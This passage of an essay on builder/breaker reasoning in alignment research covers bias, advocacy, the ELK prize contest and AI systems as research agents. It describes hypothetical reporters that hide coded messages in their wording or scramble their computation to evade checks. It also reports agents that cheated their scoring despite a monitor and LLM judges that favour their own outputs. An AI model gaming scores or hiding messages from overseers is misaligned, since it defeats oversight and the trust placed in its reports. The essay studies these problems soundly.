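Shared leanings have a similar effect on probabilities. Suppose the builder and the breaker learned from the same mentor to overestimate how often training goes wrong, which doubles both their odds. Their roles then divide the builder's odds by 3 and multiply the breaker's by 3. Pooling removes the effects of the roles but leaves the doubling, so the judge gets 33% instead of 20%. *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (2024) makes the general point that combining people's judgments reinforces any systematic error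 they share.

In the group experiments reported in *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026), a group's shared bias was the clearest predictor of poor performance. The researchers measured this bias as the distance between the group's average first answer and what the evidence supported. People in groups with a larger shared bias earned less and predicted less accurately in all three versions of the experiment, even after accounting for each person's own starting bias and confidence. People who started from a common mistake were also more open to one another's influence. These are correlations, so something else about the groups may explain part of the result.

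Alignment is especially prone to shared blind spots because the people who understand a proposal well enough to break it have usually read the same papers as the person who built it. In the diamond example, the builder and the breaker both assume that the tampering must be represented somewhere in the predictor's calculations. If that assumption is wrong, neither is likely to point it out.

### Why partisans may search harder

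So far, the builder and the breaker have had their opinions ready, but someone also has to look for evidence, and partisans may do more of it. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives an economic argument for this. In its model, an employer must choose between keeping things as they are and moving in one of two opposite directions. Evidence for either direction may exist, but the employer can't observe the effort that goes into finding it and can only offer a bonus that depends on the final decision.

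Suppose an employer hires one investigator, who earns a bonus if the decision changes the status quo. A search for evidence on either side succeeds 30% of the time, so searching one side gives the investigator a 30% chance of the bonus. Searching both raises the chance only to 42%, because evidence found on both sides cancels out and leaves the status quo in place. A sensible investigator may therefore skip the second search.

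Now suppose the employer hires two advocates, each of whom earns the bonus only if their own side wins. Searching raises an advocate's chance of winning from zero to 21% (the 30% chance of finding something times the 70% chance that the opponent finds nothing). So the same bonus gives each advocate considerably more reason to search than it gave the single investigator to make the second search. If searches succeeded half the time, the second search would add nothing to the single investigator's chance of earning the bonus, while searching would add 25 percentage points to an advocate's.

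Similarly, a theorist who invents a method and then refutes it may have nothing to publish, so it makes some sense to let a second person earn the credit for the refutation. But Dewatripont and Tirole's argument assumes that the employer can't see how carefully someone has searched and pay for that. If the employer could, one neutral investigator would be enough. The argument also requires the employer to recognise good evidence, which judges of failure stories often can't do.

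The model also leaves out motivated reasoning. Its advocates want to win but judge their own findings accurately. In practice, the desire to win makes partisans search harder, but it can also make them worse at judging what they find. A builder, for example, may sincerely misjudge a failure story.

### Arguing in groups

Psychologists have a related argument that doesn't involve money. In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) suggest that reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people. They therefore expect people to be biased when producing arguments for their own views, but fairly objective when evaluating other people's. If so, bias can be an efficient way to divide the work, since each person looks for the best case for one answer and the others test it.

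Their most striking evidence comes from Wason's card puzzle. By their account, about 10% of people solve it alone, but in some experiments groups reached 80%. Transcripts show that most people changed their minds only after someone had thoroughly convinced them that their first answer was wrong, rather than simply deferring to whoever seemed cleverest.

Another of Wason's puzzles is closer to the work of a breaker. The experimenter has a rule for sets of three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, and people try to discover it by proposing sets. Most propose sets that fit the rule they have in mind. Fewer than one in ten managed to refute their own guess, even when told to try. When the guess seemed to come from someone else, more people tried to refute it, and they gave up the guess more readily. This is good evidence for having someone other than the builder look for counterexamples.

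Mercier and Sperber attach conditions to their claim, and alignment research meets only some of them:

- The people must actually disagree. If everyone in a group already agrees, nobody criticises the arguments, and discussion makes them more confident. A breaker who secretly likes the proposal may not be enough.
- They must have a common interest in the truth. Builders and breakers do, if they are worried about the same disaster, but their careers and loyalties also pull them apart.
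- The best evidence concerns puzzles with a demonstrably correct answer. Once one person understands the card puzzle, they can show the others why the answer is right. A failure story about a future system seldom allows this.
- People must evaluate arguments more fairly than they produce them.

The last condition is doubtful. Celniker and others found that people rate studies lower when they dislike the findings. Mercier and Sperber respond to older experiments of this kind by saying that the participants already had an opinion, so they were producing arguments against the studies rather than evaluating them. That may reconcile these results with their theory, but the builder also has an opinion before hearing the breaker's story. On their account, we should trust the evaluation to a judge who has not yet formed an opinion.

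In *The Wisdom of the Small Crowd*, Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2023) simulated what happens when this condition fails. In their model, people overrate arguments for what they already believe and underrate the rest. Before discussion, the majority was right in about 84% of groups. When everyone was equally biased, discussion never raised that share.

Discussion also failed in groups with no bias, which weakens the case against letting biased people argue. After discussion, the majority was right in about 65% of unbiased groups of 11 people and 52% of unbiased groups of 501. This was partly because early speakers could sway people who were only mildly convinced of the right answer. The strength of each argument was also random, and nothing seems to have made arguments for the truth stronger. In the simulation by Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues, the better side did have an advantage,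 and groups did well.

Baccini and colleagues also gave different amounts of bias to the people who started out right and the people who started out wrong. Whether bias helped or harmed the group depended crucially on how much each side had. Balance therefore mattered in both simulations, although one concerned the number of people on each side and the other the strength of their bias.

### When stubbornness helps

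A biased researcher might also help the group by refusing to give up too soon. In *Confirmation Bias and Group Leaning 2*, Gabriel and O'Connor (2026) present a version of a model they first published in 2024. Simulated researchers choose between two options with slightly different success rates, typically 50% and 49.9%. Each researcher repeatedly tests whichever option looks better and shares the results with some of the others.

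An unlucky run of early results can make everyone abandon the better option, and once no one is testing it, they won't find out that it was better. Confirmation bias makes this less likely. A biased researcher in the model always accepts their own results but sometimes ignores other people's, especially surprising ones. At a moderate setting, if they gave someone else's result a 5% chance, they accept it about 22% of the time. The group learns more slowly, but it tests both options for longer and more often settles on the better one.

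This benefit disappears when the difference between the options is large or the researchers have plenty of data, because most groups then find the right answer anyway and bias only delays them. Researchers who ignore every result they consider sufficiently unlikely can split into permanent camps, and when this bias is strong, fewer of them end up with correct beliefs. In *Moderate confirmation bias enhances collective decision-making*, Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk used a different model of learning and also found that some confirmation bias could help groups learn.

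A builder who keeps working on debate after most colleagues have given up could help the field in this way, as long as the work keeps producing results. Kidd's defence of experiments on debate relies on something similar. But a builder who only repeats the same reply to a failure story isn't testing anything. The model also doesn't cover a builder who explains away their own failed experiments, because its simulated researchers always believe their own data. And reaching the right answer slowly is much less useful if companies build dangerous systems first.

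### Demski and Turner on the game itself

Alignment researchers have argued about whether the builder and breaker game favours one side. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Abram Demski (2022) describes it as a cooperative game. Both players want a plan that avoids catastrophe, and each is mainly responsible for avoiding one kind of mistake. The builder tries to keep them from overlooking a good plan, while the breaker tries to keep them from accepting a bad one.

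In Demski's version, an unlikely failure story doesn't automatically defeat a proposal. The builder can claim that a plan will probably work, and the players then have to estimate how probable a counterexample is. Suppose the builder assumes that at least one of several coin flips will come up heads, and the breaker objects that they could all come up tails. With ten coins, the chance of that is about one in a thousand, which may be too high if the result would be a catastrophe. With billions of coins, the chance is too small to worry about. Demski adds that an unlikely counterexample can still matter if it suggests many others.

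Demski also thinks people misread what breakers say. Many breakers have pointed out that an AI system trained by reward might learn to seize control of the reward signal, which researchers call wireheading. According to Demski, they mean only that reward by itself can't rule this out, but readers may conclude that the field expects it to happen. Demski argues that a plan that relied on systems wireheading would be about as doomed as one that relied on them not to, and that breakers would object to it too. In the comments, Alex Turner asked whether the two failures were really equally likely.

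Turner complained mainly that the game encourages people to keep "condition[ing] on speculative dangers" until they are considering only a small and contorted set of solutions. Turner's example was an AI system that first learns to imitate people and is then rewarded for approaching diamonds. At the start, it may have a concept of diamonds but no detailed picture of its own training. If so, the reward might attach its motives to diamonds before it learns to care about the reward itself. Turner accepted that this argument might fail. But breakers tend to conclude that simple reward training obviously won't work, instead of asking what would make it work or fail and running experiments to find out.

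Suppose a theorist rejects a simple method because of a danger that has a 30% chance of being real, then rejects four more methods because of independent dangers that are each just as likely. The chance that all five would have failed is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, so the theorist has almost certainly rejected at least one method that works. But nobody knows which of the five would work, and a 30% risk is far too high for anyone who gets only one attempt.

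Demski replied that players should drop a method only provisionally. In the game, they search by looking more closely at whatever seems promising, and they return to earlier ideas if they get stuck. The builder can also answer the breaker with the same arguments Turner had given, or test the disputed assumption. If people, possibly including Demski, treat every counterexample as decisive and forget to go back, Demski thought the fault was in how they play, and asked why the game itself should be biased in that direction.

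The decision rule is one possible answer to that question. If a single accepted story removes a proposal and nobody is responsible for bringing it back, even unbiased players will discard too many proposals. Demski's version avoids this only if the players actually keep estimating probabilities and returning to old ideas.

Turner and Demski both made concessions. Turner admitted not distinguishing the ideal game from the way people usually play it, and said the criticism applied to the usual way, as far as Turner could remember it. Turner also wrote a short exchange in which the builder defended reward training step by step, and agreed that a game like that would be productive. Demski admitted a bias against experiments, because it was hard to see how observations of today's systems could support confident conclusions about much more capable ones. Turner confirmed that the value of experiments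 had been most of the point.

Their remaining disagreement was about machine learning. Demski argued that a large enough network may already contain, by chance, small parts that model the training process, and that training could strengthen those parts as easily as the ones the developers want. Turner expected training to favour simpler concepts at first, and thought those concepts would shape what the system learned later. Demski replied that a measure of simplicity that reliably filtered out models of the training process would basically solve the problem of systems that deceive their developers. Nobody had found such a measure, but Demski didn't think the idea was obviously wrong.

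Turner also pointed out that Demski's argument would imply that no way of scoring a system's outputs is safe. Turner doubted that Demski believed this implication, but said it didn't make the argument any less credible. Turner instead rejected the argument because it singled out models of the training process, when early training could strengthen a huge range of other motives. One reply suggested that the failure of every scoring method might be the cleanest explanation of why alignment is so hard.

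## Arrangements that reduce the bias

Demski blamed the faults of the builder and breaker game on how people play it, so better procedures might help. Players must judge whether a failure story is realistic, when to stop searching, and how many similar stories one example represents, and no single remedy improves all three judgments. Most of the evidence on remedies comes from outside alignment.

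### Setting the standard before hearing the story

If a builder and a breaker settle on a plausibility standard after hearing the story, each can argue for the standard that gives the verdict they want. They can prevent this by writing the standard down first. Some scientific journals do something similar with registered reports, in which reviewers assess the question and planned method before the researchers collect any data, and the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the result. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that the first hypothesis held up in 96% of ordinary psychology papers but only 44% of registered reports. Some of that gap may be because researchers choose registered reports for ideas they already doubt.

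In a registered plan, researchers also state how much data they will collect, so they can't stop when they like the answer. A breaker could likewise announce a search of ten working days and report every story considered, including the ones that failed. Readers would then know whether a lone far-fetched story came from an afternoon's search or a month's.

Physicists sometimes go further and hide the answer from themselves. In *Blind analysis* (2015), MacCoun and Perlmutter recommend this practice to other sciences. A computer adds a secret number to the data or shuffles the labels. Before removing the disguise, the researchers decide which measurements to discard and which corrections to make, so they can't see how those choices affect the result. Celniker found that people rate a study's methods differently once they know its results, which suggests that blinding would help with failure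 stories too. Someone could ask a machine learning specialist which of two solutions training would favour without saying which answer would make the proposal fail. But this works only for narrow questions, because a whole failure story includes the outcome.

Wording the standard is harder, because one that just says "plausible" only postpones the argument. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was more concrete in its early 2022 contest on "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), its name for the problem of training an honest reporter in the diamond example. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which set out the rules, listed nine unfavourable assumptions, including that after someone tampers with the sensors, no further action might ever reveal that anything is wrong. A proposal had to work even if all nine were true, or its author had to argue that some were impossible or contradicted each other. Entrants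 could see in advance which stories would count against them.

A standard fixed early can still be a bad one. An entrant who thought it possible but very unlikely that all nine assumptions would hold could not win by saying so.

### Arguing against oneself

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, had students with strong views on the death penalty read about studies of whether it deters murder. Asking the students to be objective did not reduce their bias. Their bias fell when they were asked to consider, at each step, whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had found the opposite. A builder can use the same check on a failure story. If they reject the human simulator because nobody has shown that gradient descent would find it, they should ask whether anybody has shown that gradient descent would find the honest reporter.

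In a 1997 experiment by Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, which used the mock lawsuit over the Texas motorcyclist, having participants list the weaknesses in their own case reduced the average gap between the two sides' predictions of the judge's award from $21,783 to $4,674. The share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. The experiment was small, and Hippel and Hoeppner got a weaker result in a related one, which is a reason not to expect effects this large. The students also had every relevant fact in front of them. A builder can list only the weaknesses they already know about, so the exercise should help more with judging those weaknesses than with finding new ones.

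If builders are asked to list flaws in their own proposals, the list should probably be short. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, asked people to think of ways a historical event could have turned out differently. Those asked for ten found it difficult and became more convinced that the real outcome had been predictable. A builder who struggles to name ten flaws might likewise conclude that the proposal has few.

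These exercises take an hour or so, but an author who publishes the list may give reviewers reasons to reject the paper. Funders and journals could remove that disadvantage by asking everyone for such a list.

Exchanging roles asks more of people, since the builder has to look for new counterexamples. This should help keep builders from stopping too soon, though nobody seems to have tested it on researchers. ARC's contest rules gave builders a reason to try. They invited entrants to submit a broad idea with a new counterexample that defeated the whole category, and offered prizes for proposals that came with new counterexamples, so a theorist who refuted their own method could still be paid. The drawback of exchanging roles is that good builders may be poor breakers, and learning takes time away from what they do well.

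### The ELK prizes

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest for proposals on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). It offered up to $50,000 for a proposal that was new to ARC and either seemed promising enough or needed a new idea to break. According to *ELK prize results* (2022), ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. ARC set the problem, wrote the counterexamples and chose the winners, so the contest shows how much a judge has to decide when the judge also looks for the counterexamples.

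To win a prize, a proposal generally had to survive all the known counterexamples, so that ARC could defeat it only by assuming something new. But ARC itself decided what counted as new. Many entrants suggested rewarding the reporter when a second AI system could use its answers, for example to work out what was happening inside the predictor. ARC's first counterexample was a reporter that tells people what they expect to hear but hides a code for the other system in its choice of words. ARC thought a reporter could essentially always do this, so it didn't count the code as an extra assumption. Proposals that failed this way got an honourable mention.

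Other entrants blocked the code by restricting the wording or checking that the answers were consistent with one another. ARC then described a reporter that hides its code in invented details nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. It judged that this counterexample required a substantial extra assumption, and awarded prizes. Both decisions look reasonable, but in each case ARC was judging the plausibility of its own counterexample, and a prize of at least $4,000 depended on that judgment.

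ARC also had to decide when two counterexamples counted as the same. Some entrants proposed penalising a reporter for using too many parts of the predictor. The counterexample to this had the same structure as one in the original report but was technically different, so ARC found it a little ambiguous whether such proposals deserved a prize. It mostly avoided the question because other elements of the proposals needed a more complicated counterexample.

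ARC admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It expected it had made plenty of mistakes and said it had no time to correct them. Nothing suggests that these mistakes favoured the breaker. By awarding a prize to each proposal that survived the list, ARC conceded that its existing counterexamples weren't enough. This was a fairly small concession, since ARC then described a new counterexample to each main type of winning proposal, though it wasn't sure that one of these counterexamples was computationally feasible.

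ARC had a conflict-of-interest rule. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that ARC would have awarded $15,000 for proposals from Holden Karnofsky, but he was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board. The rule kept the prize money from an insider, but ARC still judged its own board member's work.

Publishing the reasons for the verdicts did more to expose mistakes. One entrant protested that ARC's counterexamples didn't apply to their proposal. After a long exchange, the researcher defending the verdict realised he had been looking at a different submission by the same entrant. He agreed that the right submission seemed more promising than proposals that a hidden code could defeat, and sketched another way it might fail.

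An outside judge would have had no stake in the counterexamples, but would have needed to learn the subject and then read 197 proposals. An easier check would be to give outsiders a random sample of 20 proposals, with the names and verdicts removed, and see how often they agreed with ARC.

### Opponents who agree on a test

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together, so neither side can later complain that the test was unfair. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. Most had found the projects harder than ordinary research but thought the results were better. Serious conflict was rare. One scholar discovered that an analytic choice by their own team had partly caused the contradiction they were trying to explain. Scholars rarely gave up their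 theories, however, and one said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied to the survey, so these accounts are probably more positive than the average experience.

The closest example to alignment is a project on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people worried about this and 11 sceptics. All the worried participants were experts in relevant fields, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events. Over eight weeks in 2023, the two groups read background material, argued online and in video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their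 minds, mostly ones that would be resolved by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

The two groups' estimates barely converged. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The discussion may have contributed little even to the worried group's small decrease, since three of the six who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

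Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between them. This suggests that exchanging roles may not settle disputes by itself. Different expectations for the next few years didn't explain much of the gap either. One of the best questions for narrowing it was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

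The groups differed much more about what happens after 2030. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 (the medians were 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group). But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their estimates were much closer, at 40% and 30%, for a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years.

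The two groups disagreed partly about the standard for plausibility. The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting and wanted demonstrations. Failure stories are usually theoretical arguments with several steps. Finding out whether AI can avoid shutdown would not settle how much weight such arguments deserve.

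The project's results don't show how much of the gap came from motivated reasoning. The Forecasting Research Institute raised the possibility but didn't test it, and two unbiased groups with very different starting beliefs could also have stayed far apart. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. That could reflect loyalty, but the institute thought it more likely that people expect colleagues they trust to change their minds only for good reasons.

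Most of the project's questions won't have answers until 2030, but a related 2022 tournament with 169 participants already has some results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Their short-term records therefore don't yet give a reason to trust one group more than the other.

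An adversarial collaboration therefore takes a lot of effort to change minds about AI risk, at least when the disagreement is this broad. This one did find where the participants disagreed, which Christiano and Alfour ran out of time to do properly. The method should work better for a single failure story that implies a prediction about systems people can already train.

### AI systems as builders and breakers

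An AI system may favour its own work even though it has no salary or friendships at stake. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that language models scored their own summaries higher than summaries that people considered equally good. The better a model was at recognising its own writing, the more it favoured it. The models tested are now old, but the finding is still a reason not to let the AI system that wrote a proposal judge the failure stories against it. Removing the author's name may not be enough, because the system may recognise its own writing.

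AI systems can already do some alignment research well. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes work at Anthropic in which agents built on the model Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery, in smaller models. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it for about half an hour and received a score from a separate program. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a standard test that the agents had never seen. The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults the researchers had proposed ideas for. The comparison favored the agents, because they could try about 150 methods per fault and keep the best, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas.

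Chen and colleagues chose faults that had benchmarks partly so that they could use a benchmark, instead of "a fallible human", to determine whether a method worked. They contrast these tasks with eliciting latent knowledge, where human judges could miss an automated researcher's mistakes. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether an AI system can judge a disputed failure story. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, similarly distinguishes research that people can check by experiment or proof from "conceptual" research, which they can evaluate only by thinking about it. He expects conceptual research to be harder to automate safely, but suggests using AI systems to do a great deal of the other kind, including experiments on how well people and AI systems evaluate research.

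The agents at Anthropic worked under rules much like those for registered reports. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, which nobody could change once the results were in. A monitor, also built on Claude Opus 4.8, checked that the code matched the paper. Chen and colleagues still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model and hoped that chance would raise its score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In other cases, agents copied the benchmark's format into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. Their written reasoning makes this look closer to deliberate advocacy than to motivated reasoning, but both lead to stopping when the result is good. An AI breaker that earns a reward for each accepted failure story might learn to write persuasive ones.

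AI breakers' main advantage is that they can search for much longer. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. People can also inspect an agent's whole search afterwards. But long searches may keep returning to the same ideas. Of the methods the agents proposed against flattery, 98% followed the same published approach. A hundred copies of one model shouldn't count as a hundred independent breakers, and a monitor built on the same model may share its blind spots. The curl project's trouble with AI-written bug reports also suggests that as failure stories become easier to produce, people will have to spend more time judging them.

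### A scrambled human simulator

An exchange in the ELK contest shows how these remedies could work together. A human simulator must predict what people will believe, so parts of its computation should be useful for predicting human behaviour. Some entrants proposed penalising any reporter whose computation could easily be reused that way. ARC replied that training might produce a human simulator with scrambled computation, which would avoid the penalty because no other system could use it.

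One entrant objected that scrambling takes enormous computing resources. In 2017, the strongest known kind took 23.5 minutes and 11.6 gigabytes to disguise a trivial function of 32 inputs. The reply was that scrambling should multiply the resources needed by a fixed amount, whereas the gap between what an honest reporter needs and what a human simulator needs could be arbitrarily large. The entrant conceded that this argument was enough for the contest's worst-case standard, but still expected scrambling to fail in practice.

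Suppose a builder and a breaker are deciding what to do about this proposal. The numbers from here on are invented. Before discussing any stories, they agree to stop research on the proposal if a story against it is more than 50% likely, and not to rely on it in a released system if any story is more than 1% likely. The breaker will spend ten days looking for stories and keep a log. All forms of scrambling will count as one story.

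They split the story into three claims and separately write down a probability for each, assuming the earlier claims are true. Then each lists the main weaknesses in their own case and revises. The builder admits that the 2017 figures are for a much stronger kind of scrambling than the story needs. The breaker admits to not having shown that training would find a scrambled reporter, only that one would score well.

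| Claim | Builder at first | Breaker at first | Builder revised | Breaker revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human simulator is simpler than an honest reporter | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| It is still simpler after scrambling | 30% | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Training finds the scrambled version | 25% | 70% | 25% | 40% |
| All three | 6% | 50% | 12% | 29% |

They swap roles for a week. The builder designs the scrambling that they think takes the least computation, and the breaker tries to detect it. This gives them ideas for an experiment on a small simulated vault, where they know the truth and can train reporters under the proposed penalty. They agree beforehand that scrambling has a 60% chance of appearing in the experiment if the third claim is true and a 15% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4 if it appears and about 0.47 if it doesn't.

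If scrambling appears, the builder's probability for the third claim rises from 25% to 57% and the breaker's from 40% to 73%. Their probabilities for the whole story become 27% and 52% if scrambling appears, and fall to about 7% and 17% if it doesn't.

Suppose it does appear. A judge who has worked on neither side receives the two estimates without names, checks the experiment, and combines the estimates using the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 39%. Research on the proposal continues, but nobody may rely on it in a released system. The builder and the breaker now disagree most about whether a human simulator stays simpler after scrambling, so their next experiment should measure how many resources the builder's scrambling requires as the simulated vault gets larger.
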